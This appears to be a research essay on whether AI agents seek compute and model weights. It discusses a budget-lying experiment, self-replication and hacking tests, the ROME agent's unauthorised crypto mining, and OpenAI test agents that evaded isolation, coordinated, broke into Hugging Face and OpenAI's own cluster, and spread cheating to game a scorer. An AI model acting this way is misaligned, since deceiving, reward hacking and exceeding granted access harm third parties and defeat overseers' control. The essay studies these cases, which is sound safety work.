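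GPT-5 may have lied more often to prevent losses than to secure gains partly because a team with $3 million needs its third million more than it needs a fourth. The gap is smaller, but still present, when the changes are proportional. GPT-5 lied about 40% of the time to prevent the budget from being halved, a loss of $1.5 million, and about 20% of the time to get it doubled, a gain of $3 million. In another comparison, a lie would leave the team with $4 million and honesty would leave it with $3 million. GPT-5 lied 26% of the time when the team already had the $4 million and 2% of the time when it didn't.

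Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments don't predict this, because an agent that cares only about what it ends up with should treat those last two situations alike. The model may have picked up people's dislike of losses from its training text, or it may treat a defensive lie as more excusable. The result also comes from a single scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 didn't show it. Sonnet 4.6 often wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it's unclear whether newer models have lost the asymmetry or just recognised the test. If the asymmetry holds more widely, agents would more readily defend compute they already use than take new compute.

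### What agents can do when told to

Capability tests give the agent its goal, so they don't show whether it would choose that goal itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute built an early one, RepliBench, in 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarises RepliBench as splitting self-replication into obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a system, installing them on other machines and keeping them running. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

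That standard is less demanding than it sounds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰,

which passes 50% once *s* reaches about 7%. The institute also scored every step separately, so a good result didn't show that a model could carry out the whole sequence.

In its May 2026 study of self-replication, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, instructed agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. The researchers had deliberately made the server easy to break into and given it no defences. The published success rates leave out runs in which the model refused, which raises the rates considerably for some models.

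| Model | Successes | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% of 36 | 6% of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% of 36 | 73% of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0% of 47 | 0% of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |

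The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5 as a successor, while the Qwen agents copied their own weights. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6 model spread from its first machine to three more, in different countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy continued the work without human help.

In a minority of successful runs, the agent worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead of transferring the weights from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did so most often. This shows familiarity with model hubs, which supports the argument that agents know ML infrastructure well. It isn't evidence that agents want the hubs themselves, because the download was a sensible way to do the assigned job and involved no break-in at the hub.

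The Palisade servers were very easy targets, but later tests removed much of the doubt about whether the results would carry over to a properly built network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) covers a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose builders reviewed its security design and did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

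The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute. Even allowing for the head start, this is a very large advance on hacking a purpose-built easy target. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

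These results don't show what the models would target if they could choose. In the earlier formula, greater skill lowers the chance of failure *p* and the effort included in the cost *k*. It does so for banks and hospitals as well as for GPU clusters, so a more capable agent can reach more targets but has no new reason to favour one kind. The exception would be if an agent already wanted GPU clusters but couldn't reach them because they were better defended, in which case greater skill would bring them within reach.

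A model can be capable of breaking rules without being inclined to. When told to break into a server and install a model, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse, but it took no forbidden shortcuts in 168 runs of ordinary office work. The same model usually tried to cheat on METR's hard programming task, so its behaviour evidently depends a great deal on the task.

### The missing experiment

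None of these studies gave an agent access to two equally useful resources, only one of them ML infrastructure, and recorded which it took. Such an experiment would test the prediction much more directly than the studies above.

Suppose an agent runs a translation service that produces 100 pages an hour over an eight-hour day. It can reach two idle assets that belong to other teams, but it has no permission to use them. One is a GPU account, which would let it run more translation jobs. The other is a prepaid contract with a human translation agency. Using either would take one command, add 20 pages an hour, break the same rule and leave the same log entry.

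The researchers would then vary the goal. The agent can meet a target of 700 pages without either asset. At 800 pages a day, it would miss a target of 900, but either asset would raise its output to 960. If the goal were to translate as many pages as possible, the agent would do best by taking both, which would raise its output to 1,120.

| View | Target of 700 pages | Target of 900 pages | As many pages as possible |
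|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting preference for ML infrastructure | Sometimes takes the GPUs | Takes the GPUs more often than the translators | Takes the GPUs first, or only the GPUs |
| Task need, with no preference | Takes nothing | Takes either, about equally often | Takes either first, and often both |
| Habit from training | Takes the GPUs if the set-up looks familiar | Same | Same |

A further version could make the task require something that neither asset supplies, such as the client's signature. An agent that seeks only what the task requires should look for the signature and ignore the GPUs, while one that wants compute for its own sake might take them anyway.

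The hardest part would be making the two assets equal. An agent might find the GPUs easier to use because it knows the software, or doubt that the translators would deliver on time. The researchers could check this beforehand by instructing other runs of the same model to use each asset and measuring the gain. They should also avoid the problems in earlier tests. Given Sehwag and colleagues' results, the two commands should have equally harmless names. Both assets should also be things to gain, given the budget experiment, because an agent that takes GPUs it was about to lose may only be avoiding a loss. The prompt shouldn't praise initiative or mention resources, although any instruction to produce as much as possible comes close to this.

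The number of runs needed depends on how often agents take anything at all. Researchers need about 85 runs in which the agent takes exactly one of the two assets, or takes one before the other, to tell a 65–35 split from an even one with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the rates from the office tasks carried over, researchers would need about 480 runs in total with the approved route blocked (a rate of 17.6%) and about 4,200 with it open (2.0%).

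Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost around $300. At the same price, 4,200 runs would cost about $750, so money can't be what has held this experiment back. A convincing version would need more than one scenario, since thousands of runs set in the same translation office might show only how models behave in that setting. It would also need jobs outside computing, where an agent has less reason to think of GPUs first.

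Incidents outside the laboratory can't replace such a test. When an agent called ROME diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining, for example, nobody had set up an equally useful alternative that it could have taken instead.

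## The ROME agent that diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining

ROME is an AI agent for software work, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's long technical report on building it, includes about a page on an agent that mined cryptocurrency on the training servers' GPUs without being asked. Mining means performing huge numbers of calculations for a chance to earn digital coins. Unlike the controlled tests, which were set up to tempt an agent, this happened during ordinary work, and nobody had arranged to record the agent's reasons.

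### What the team reported

ROME has 30 billion parameters and builds on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The team trained it to write and repair code, run commands and carry out multi-step tasks. It first learned from code and from recordings of stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude, doing similar tasks. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks, which it attempted inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code). An attempt earned a reward only if the finished work passed all of the task's automatic tests, and training made rewarded behaviour more likely.

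The team learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach internal network resources, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

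Besides probing the network and mining, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The team writes that the task prompts didn't request any of this behaviour and that the tasks didn't require it. The mining took compute away from training and raised costs. The team doesn't report how many GPUs the agent used, for how long, in how many episodes, or whether it earned any cryptocurrency.

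In response, the team gathered the logs from its whole dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories. It then collected, bought and generated examples of risky situations, and built a system that planted hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks. It also produced model runs that avoided the hazards, for later training. ROME went into production use, but the benchmarks on which the team evaluated it measure skill with tools and long tasks, so they don't show whether the new training made it safer.

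### What the coverage added

Few people noticed the passage until March 2026, when Alexander Long, founder of the AI research company Pluralis, drew attention to it on X. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) then attributed a motive to the agent, saying it had apparently decided that more compute and money would help it complete its tasks. BlockEden.xyz (2026) compared the agent to an intern who embezzles company funds to hire extra help. The Cryptonomist's *Researchers uncover rogue alibaba ai behavior after experimental agent secretly mines crypto* (2026) described the agent as "probing for extra compute", and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* described mining as a way to get a high score.

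None of this is in the team's account. It mentions no purchase, plan to spend coins or reasoning by the agent about money, and it doesn't give a purpose for the network probing. Coins also couldn't have raised the agent's score directly, because the score depended on passing the tests.

Much of the added story seems to rest on the team's description of the events as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to instrumental convergence, and "instrumental" suggests that the agent mined as a means to something else. But a side effect isn't an aim, so the phrase can also mean that mining was an accidental by-product of training. The team doesn't explain which it meant. Max Spero of Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, posted that the software classified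 this passage as AI-written and most of the rest as human. Detectors make mistakes, and researchers can use AI to write up real events, but the result is another reason not to read too much into the word "instrumental".

Some news reports also misstated what the team did or ruled out. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the researchers tightened the model's restrictions, but the response described in *Let It Flow* was new data and training. heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that they ruled out prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, but they ruled out only that the task prompts had asked for mining.

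Nearly all the reports go back to the same page, so their number adds little to the evidence. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, offers little independent confirmation. Its summary is AI-generated, and its stated grounds for counting the case as an incident concern other events, including a wrongful-death lawsuit and AI-powered toys.

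### Compute the agent already had

The GPUs were part of the team's own allocation. By the team's account, the agent diverted them to mining and didn't obtain any more. The incident is therefore evidence that the agent misused compute it already had, but not that it tried to acquire more.

The case therefore supports the claim that agents may use resources in ways nobody told them to. It's much weaker evidence that they prefer ML infrastructure, because there is no sign that the agent passed over another useful resource to get the GPUs. The closest it came to searching was trying to reach the internal network, where it could have been looking for almost anything. The team doesn't mention any attempt to take model weights, API keys or access to a model hub.

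As far as the team reports, the agent also didn't use the GPUs to run AI, although a single data-centre GPU could have held a second copy of ROME. The team released the weights publicly, so an agent built on the finished model wouldn't have to steal them. Mining doesn't keep an agent running or help it reason for longer. If the agent was really trying to mine, it was trading compute for money, which fits the rival prediction that agents would seek money at least as well as it fits a preference for compute. Even that reading is uncertain, since compute may have been the only thing the agent had to trade.

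The diversion might also have hindered the agent. The team's system has a shared pool of GPUs that alternates between running the model and training it. The team doesn't say which GPUs were used for mining, but if they came from that pool, mining left less capacity for the agent's own attempts.

### Whether the agent was responsible

The team's evidence against an ordinary break-in is the match between the alerts and the agent's activity, together with the model's logs. How much the match proves depends on how busy the agents were. Suppose there were ten alerts that had nothing to do with any agent. If agents were using tools 10% of the time, the chance that all ten alerts would coincide with tool use is

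0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

If at least one agent was using a tool 99% of the time, the chance that ten alerts at random times would all coincide with tool use is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, so during a large run some agent would nearly always be using a tool. The match between alerts and tool use is therefore strong evidence only if the team traced each alert to a particular machine and episode. Its reference to "specific episodes" suggests that it did, but it published no figures.

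The model's logs are better evidence that the agent itself did the mining. Criminals have mined on Alibaba's cloud before, as the security company Trend Micro has documented, but neither an intruder working separately from the agent nor an employee mining on the side would appear in the logs as a series of the agent's own tool calls.

An outsider could still have acted through the agent. A file might have contained a hidden instruction, or the agent might have unknowingly run software that contained a miner. In either case, the agent would have started the steps that led to the traffic, which is consistent with the logs. The team knew about such risks, because it later planted malicious files and instructions in its practice tasks, but it doesn't report checking for them in the episodes that set off the alerts.

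The model's identity is also somewhat uncertain. The passage refers to "the agent" and never names ROME. It appears in the part of *Let It Flow* about preparing data, a stage at which the team used other models to produce example runs, and the safety examples it describes went into "subsequent" training. However, the team matched the alerts to reinforcement learning records and attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which suggests that the model was ROME or an early version of it. If it was one of the stronger models that supplied examples, ROME's training can't have been the cause.

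### Why an agent might mine

If the agent did start the mining without outside influence, the explanation that gets the most attention is that it sought money or compute as a means to an end. Some AI safety commentators treated the case as the first confirmed example of this outside a test. Others answered that the causes of a model's behaviour are hard to diagnose and that the team had given no grounds for its diagnosis.

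The critics have the stronger argument. Each task had the bounded goal of passing a set of tests, and the team writes that mining wasn't needed for this. The team had also removed tasks that relied on unstable outside services, so it's hard to see what the agent could have bought that would have helped. The agent may have lost track of its task during a long attempt and taken up another goal for which money was useful, but no published evidence supports this or rules it out.

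A second explanation is exploration. During reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and acts with some randomness, so a few attempts will include strange actions. The team trained ROME on more than a million recorded runs. If a model tried mining in only one run in 100,000 (a hypothetical rate), a million runs would contain about ten cases.

Training can also reinforce a useless action by accident. The team's method gives credit to every step in a successful attempt, where a step is a stretch of work that normally ends in a tool call. It multiplies that credit by a factor γ for each step that remains, as Turner and colleagues' model does with later rewards. If γ were 0.9, a mining step ten steps before the end would get about 35% of the credit given to the last step, even if it had contributed nothing. Over many attempts these accidents should roughly cancel out, because useless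 steps also occur in failed attempts. Mining would become steadily more common only if attempts that included it tended to succeed more often than those that didn't.

The team found that the alerts recurred with "no clear temporal pattern", whereas OpenAI found that its model's out-of-bounds probing increased over part of a training run. The team's account therefore fits rare, scattered accidents better than a habit that training was strengthening, although firewall alerts are only a rough measure of how often an agent tried something.

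Exploration doesn't explain why the agent mined cryptocurrency instead of doing something else equally useless, but imitation could. The team's training data drew on about a million GitHub repositories and on command-line sessions from developer forums, including some about system administration. Material like this probably includes mining software and accounts of attacks. QOSHE's *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026), a column from the Australian newspaper The Age, also suggests that the training may have been weighted towards cryptocurrency in some way.

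A more specific version of this explanation appeared in a March 2026 post on X by FutureLab2025, an account that some readers took to be the Alibaba team's. According to the post, a model was asked to investigate abnormal processor use on a server, but it strayed from the task and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. High processor use is easy to associate with mining, and Alibaba Cloud's own security guide lists use above 80% as a sign of it. If the post is right, the agent simulated the miner to give the investigation something to find, and needn't have had any use for coins.

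If the post is genuine, this seems the most likely explanation of the mining. It fits the statement that the agent was never prompted to mine, because the agent was prompted to investigate. But it describes one task, while the alerts came from several runs, and it doesn't explain the connection to an outside computer. A simulation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent diverted enough GPU capacity to raise costs, unless the simulated miner did real calculations.

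### Records that would decide between the explanations

The team has already gathered its logs, so it may well have most of the records needed. Neither Alibaba nor the lead author, Weixun Wang, replied to The Block's questions before it published its article.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Seeking resources as a means | The agent refers to a use for money or compute, or later tries to spend what it gained |
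| Exploration | Mining is rare and appears among many other pointless actions, in tasks of all kinds |
| A habit strengthened by training | Mining becomes more common in later versions of the model |
| Imitation | Mining occurs mainly in tasks about server security, or closely follows examples in the training data |
| Outside interference | The miner or an instruction to run it was in the agent's files before it acted |
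| A different model | The logs for those episodes name one of the models that supplied examples |

The team built its sandboxes to be reproducible, so it could also rerun the same tasks with saved versions of ROME and with the stronger models, and count how often each one mined cryptocurrency.

The payment address might be the most revealing record, since a mining program normally needs one to receive the coins. An address belonging to a known criminal group or an employee would point to interference, and a made-up one would suggest a simulation or a copied example. An agent seeking money would have needed an address it could spend from.

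## What OpenAI's agents sought when they broke into Hugging Face

Alibaba's team hasn't published the logs that might explain ROME's mining, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is much better documented in public. Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions, OpenAI published a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. All three describe agents trying to beat a test, but they differ on what the agents hoped to find. None set out to check whether the agents wanted compute or model weights.

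### From a cybersecurity test to Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI agent can exploit security flaws in software. Each task names one flaw in a program, which the agent must use to reach a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions rule out other routes. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route because the flaw does not give access to the flag. Many agents were therefore unintentionally given tasks they could not complete as instructed.

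Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. Some of them found they could leave messages on an internal service they all used. About 1,200 ended up sharing a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% of those in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

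Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, which was all they needed to submit for a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for a way to make flags they already had look legitimate, which was unnecessary because OpenAI's version didn't check this. The task-need explanation is about what agents think a task lacks, and these agents thought theirs lacked a way past the scorer.

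On July 9, agents took over a computing environment that someone was renting from the cloud company Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet. The next day, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. By the morning of July 11, agents could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own code there. About 700 agents took part. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of its investigation. The investigation reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, when Hugging Face shut the agents out.

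Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files. The confirmation lowered the chance of failure, *p* in the earlier formula, but did not make the site any more useful to them.

### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, and label every reason each agent appeared to have for taking part.

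| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

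These counts are rough because the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail. For their analysis, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered some of the attackers, and found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. The sample also covers only agents that joined at the peak, so it is weak evidence about those that started the attack.

The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials seem to offer the best support for a preference for ML infrastructure, but that support is limited. At least 63 of them were also interested in the scorer, since only three of the 100 agents lacked the scorer label. The infrastructure label also covers anything from stolen passwords to GPUs, so it doesn't show how many agents wanted compute. When the AI had to choose a main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60%, solutions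 or records of other runs for about 30%, and other reasons for the remaining 10% or so.

Hugging Face and OpenAI put more emphasis on answers. In the summary that Schneier on Security quotes, Hugging Face concludes that the agents wanted to "steal the test solutions", and OpenAI describes agents that looked for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues' emphasis on the scorer seems more convincing, because the agents already had the flags and many were very confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face also had to infer the motive from records of what the agents did. But the disagreement hardly affects the prediction about ML infrastructure, because the scorer's code and the answers are both information about the test. On either account, the agents were mainly after something their tasks seemed to lack.

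Some agents were looking for something much less specific. The one that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that records of other agents' attempts might contain new ideas even if every attempt had failed. It also noted that it had a large budget left and could help the others. This fits the looser version of the task-need explanation.

The agents did value compute in one respect. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more of its budget left, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. In effect, cooperation gave the project more compute without anyone taking any.

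Other agents were willing to give up their remaining budget. Several of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them, so organisers recruited volunteers, mostly agents with little budget left. One agent with a very large budget also agreed, after deciding that its chance of success might already be close to zero. An agent that wanted to keep running, or wanted compute for its own sake, would have had reason to refuse. An agent that wanted to pass the test but saw no way to do so had little use for its budget except to help the others.

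### What they took and what they left alone

On July 16, before anyone had connected the break-in to OpenAI, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site), and had checked the software it publishes and found it clean. Later findings from Hugging Face and OpenAI make it possible to sort what the agents reached by type.

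| Asset | What the agents reached | Main known or likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The rented environment at Modal, 41 of the containers in which Hugging Face processes data, and wide access to one of its clusters | Reaching the internet and finding more credentials and data |
| Model weights | None reported | None reported |
| Credentials | Users' exposed keys, then keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code and staff messaging | Getting further into Hugging Face |
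| Hosting platforms | Users' Hugging Face accounts and an account on another storage service | Storing and sharing files |
| Data and code | Five customer datasets that appear connected to the test, and four private code repositories | Looking for information about the test, at least in the case of the datasets |

The absence of weights is notable because Hugging Face stores so many models. The company's summary says the five datasets were the only customer content the agents accessed, which should rule out customers' private models. It's harder to say whether any agent considered taking weights. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve AI searches across their transcripts for behaviour such as helping other agents or attacking third parties, but none was specifically for attempts to obtain weights or compute. Copying a public model wouldn't have left signs of theft either, because anyone can download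 one.

The agents used other people's compute to get to something else, and no published account describes them using it to run AI models, copy themselves or mine cryptocurrency. By July 12 they also held keys to several of Hugging Face's cloud accounts, which might have allowed them to start more machines. The incident resembles the missing experiment in that agents had more than one kind of asset within reach and mostly pursued data about their test. However, the test gave them a clear reason to want data and much less reason to want GPUs. The result is therefore evidence against a strong, general desire for compute, but little evidence for or against a weaker preference.

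One transcript does suggest otherwise. An agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service noted that nobody on the board had forbidden using them outside Hugging Face, and apparently concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. Wijk and colleagues don't report what it did next. It may have wanted more compute, or it may still have been looking for the scorer.

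The coordinating agent that seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face fits the task-need explanation better, because it did so after finding no link to the programs in its test. But this is weak evidence. The transcript ends shortly afterwards, and Wijk and colleagues caution that the agent may have run out of budget, finished its task or stopped for some other reason. The agent had also recognised beforehand that a link was unlikely, and it wasn't one of the attack's main organisers.

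Other agents carried on, and on July 12 they downloaded a 731 MB private file from CyberGym, a test that shares many of ExploitGym's tasks. Hours later, agents were still copying Hugging Face's source code. A strict version of the task-need explanation would predict that they'd stop once they had what they needed. But the file may not have given them that, since Wijk and colleagues attribute part of that day's fall in activity to a lack of results that would help against the scorer. OpenAI doesn't say why the agents copied the code. They may have hoped to find something about the test in it, or they may have had a habit of collecting whatever attackers usually collect.

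A few agents set their own limits. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it that way, but continued the attack. Another found email credentials in the Modal environment and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for permission, but dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access). So the agents considered getting help from a person, as one of the rival predictions would suggest, but rejected it on ethical grounds, though such concerns rarely stopped them from breaking into servers.

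### Earlier attempts in May

OpenAI's agents had started turning to Hugging Face two months earlier, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI traces the behaviour to ordinary training tasks that had accidentally become impossible. On May 8, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files. It tried to get around the restriction and failed. On May 12, another agent lacked a protein database file it needed for its task, and it left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it.

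The next day, a third agent needed the same file. It searched Hugging Face because it reasoned that the exercise might have come from there, and used a key that someone had exposed publicly. On May 26, agents found six more exposed keys and set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service that gave them another route to the web. They first used the program to search for a file they had been trying to download. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting these events to the July break-in.

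In each of these cases, the agent was missing something specific, which favours the task-need explanation. The cases also suggest why Hugging Face appears repeatedly. People publish datasets and AI tests there, so an agent working on an AI exercise has good reason to expect to find its materials on the site. An agent working on a tax return would presumably look elsewhere. This supports the prediction that model hubs attract agents whose tasks come from AI research, which is narrower than Sutskever's prediction.

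The agents also used hosting in May, but only to reach the web. As far as OpenAI reports, the program they set up didn't run a model.

The behaviour also returned after OpenAI tried to stop it. On June 26, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the internal service they were using to communicate. Staff investigated an alert the next day but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' heavy use brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the agents' messages, and resumed testing on July 7. By July 8, agents were leaving each other messages again.

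### What made the agents willing to break in

The best quantitative evidence for the task-need explanation is OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. These figures may understate the connection. ExploitGym's creators estimate that at least 30% of the 898 tasks, or about 270, are impossible by the intended route, yet models have failed every time on only 198. If the estimate is right, models must have found the right answer to roughly 70 tasks by some other route, so some of the "solved" tasks on the board were probably also impossible by the intended route.

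Blocked tasks can't fully explain the break-ins, however. OpenAI found that break-ins during the same test can be more than 100 times rarer with the set-up that customers get, even though the impossible tasks presumably remain impossible.

The size of this effect is uncertain. OpenAI attributes the drop to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to the set-up of Codex, its coding tool, in another. The word "can" may also refer to the best result rather than a typical one. But even a tenfold drop would show that a blocked task leads to a break-in far more often under some conditions than others.

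Training probably made the research model more willing to break in. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own results with those of a hidden original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it exactly and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model. In one of those runs, agents also became much more likely to share data they weren't supposed to, although the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same.

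The model had also been in training while the earlier message board and unintended internet access were available. It may have learned that looking for other agents and for a way onto the internet tends to be useful. This supports the prediction that agents follow habits from training, and it helps explain how quickly the July agents used the message board once they found it. It doesn't explain why they chose Hugging Face, a target they seem to have inferred from their tasks.

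### How cheating spreads between agents

Many of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face joined after seeing others take part, so the attack is weaker evidence of a shared tendency than 700 independent decisions would be. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. One agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

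An experiment from November 2026 suggests that such examples have a large effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. These tasks were blocked, like the impossible ones in ExploitGym, but the instructions gave agents an explicit honest option. They prohibited cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

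| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The figures in the table come from GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used for most of the 17 experiments. Seeing an accepted cheat also made cheating more likely in every other OpenAI model tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

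Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Seeing honest teammates fail had a smaller effect. Of the agents that saw six such teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The July message board probably encouraged cheating in both ways, because many agents used it to report that their tasks were impossible and to share ways to cheat.

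An objection from another agent could help if it came early enough. When one teammate had cheated and the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, one warning reduced the number of cheaters from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. After an automatic check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In July, one objection stopped the email to the dataset's owner. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that their actions were out of bounds, but very rarely held back because of it.

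Vaid's experiments help to explain how a break-in could spread to hundreds of agents, but they don't measure whether agents take resources or show what those agents would look for. All the tasks involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The effect also depended on the situation, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

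If most of the 700 were following others, the best evidence about what agents seek comes from the few that chose the target. Wijk and colleagues trace the search for Hugging Face credentials to the agent that had started the message board. On July 9, it found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another AI model's attempts at CyberGym. It thought the records might be useful and suggested asking the board whether anyone had credentials. The attack seems to have begun with an agent that wanted data relevant to its test. If the same records had been on a university's website, it might well have looked for a way into the university instead.

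### Access to OpenAI's own cluster

On July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, agents got further into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a cluster in its cloud. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and used access material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reports that agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some for its security tools. These later events are relevant to the prediction that agents would seek compute inside the company that built them. Control of a company's own machines is also part of what an agent would need for the rogue deployment that Cotra forecast.

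OpenAI's timeline suggests that the agents were still working on the test. Less than an hour after agents gained full control of one of the underlying machines, an agent took over the container that held the program it was supposed to attack. About 45 minutes later, OpenAI recorded the capture of a flag through the kind of attack the test was meant to measure. Staff began stopping the test three minutes later. OpenAI doesn't report that agents took weights, started extra copies of themselves or used the cluster to run AI models, and it doesn't say whether the cluster had any GPUs.

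Some signs suggest that the agents wanted to keep their access. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created on the internal service. Such accounts would be useful to an agent that intended to come back, but equally useful to hundreds of agents that all needed the service for their tests. The agents' reasoning might show why they created the accounts, but Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered events only up to July 13.

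## How well hubs, cloud platforms and model weights are protected

If ML infrastructure were easier to break into than everything else, an agent could target it without having any special interest in it. In the earlier formula, poor security lowers the chance of failure *p* and the effort included in *k*, so an agent that valued GPUs and money equally would go after whichever was less protected. The July break-in showed that capable agents could get into one model hub, but they had no reason to try a bank, so we can't conclude that the hub was the easier target.

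### Why model hubs are hard to secure

A model hub is meant to accept almost any file from almost anyone, and its computers open many of those files automatically, for instance to display a sample of a dataset. A bank's website accepts a much narrower range of input, such as payment details and perhaps a photograph of a passport. In its first account of the July intrusion, Hugging Face described data processing as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed", and the intrusion started there.

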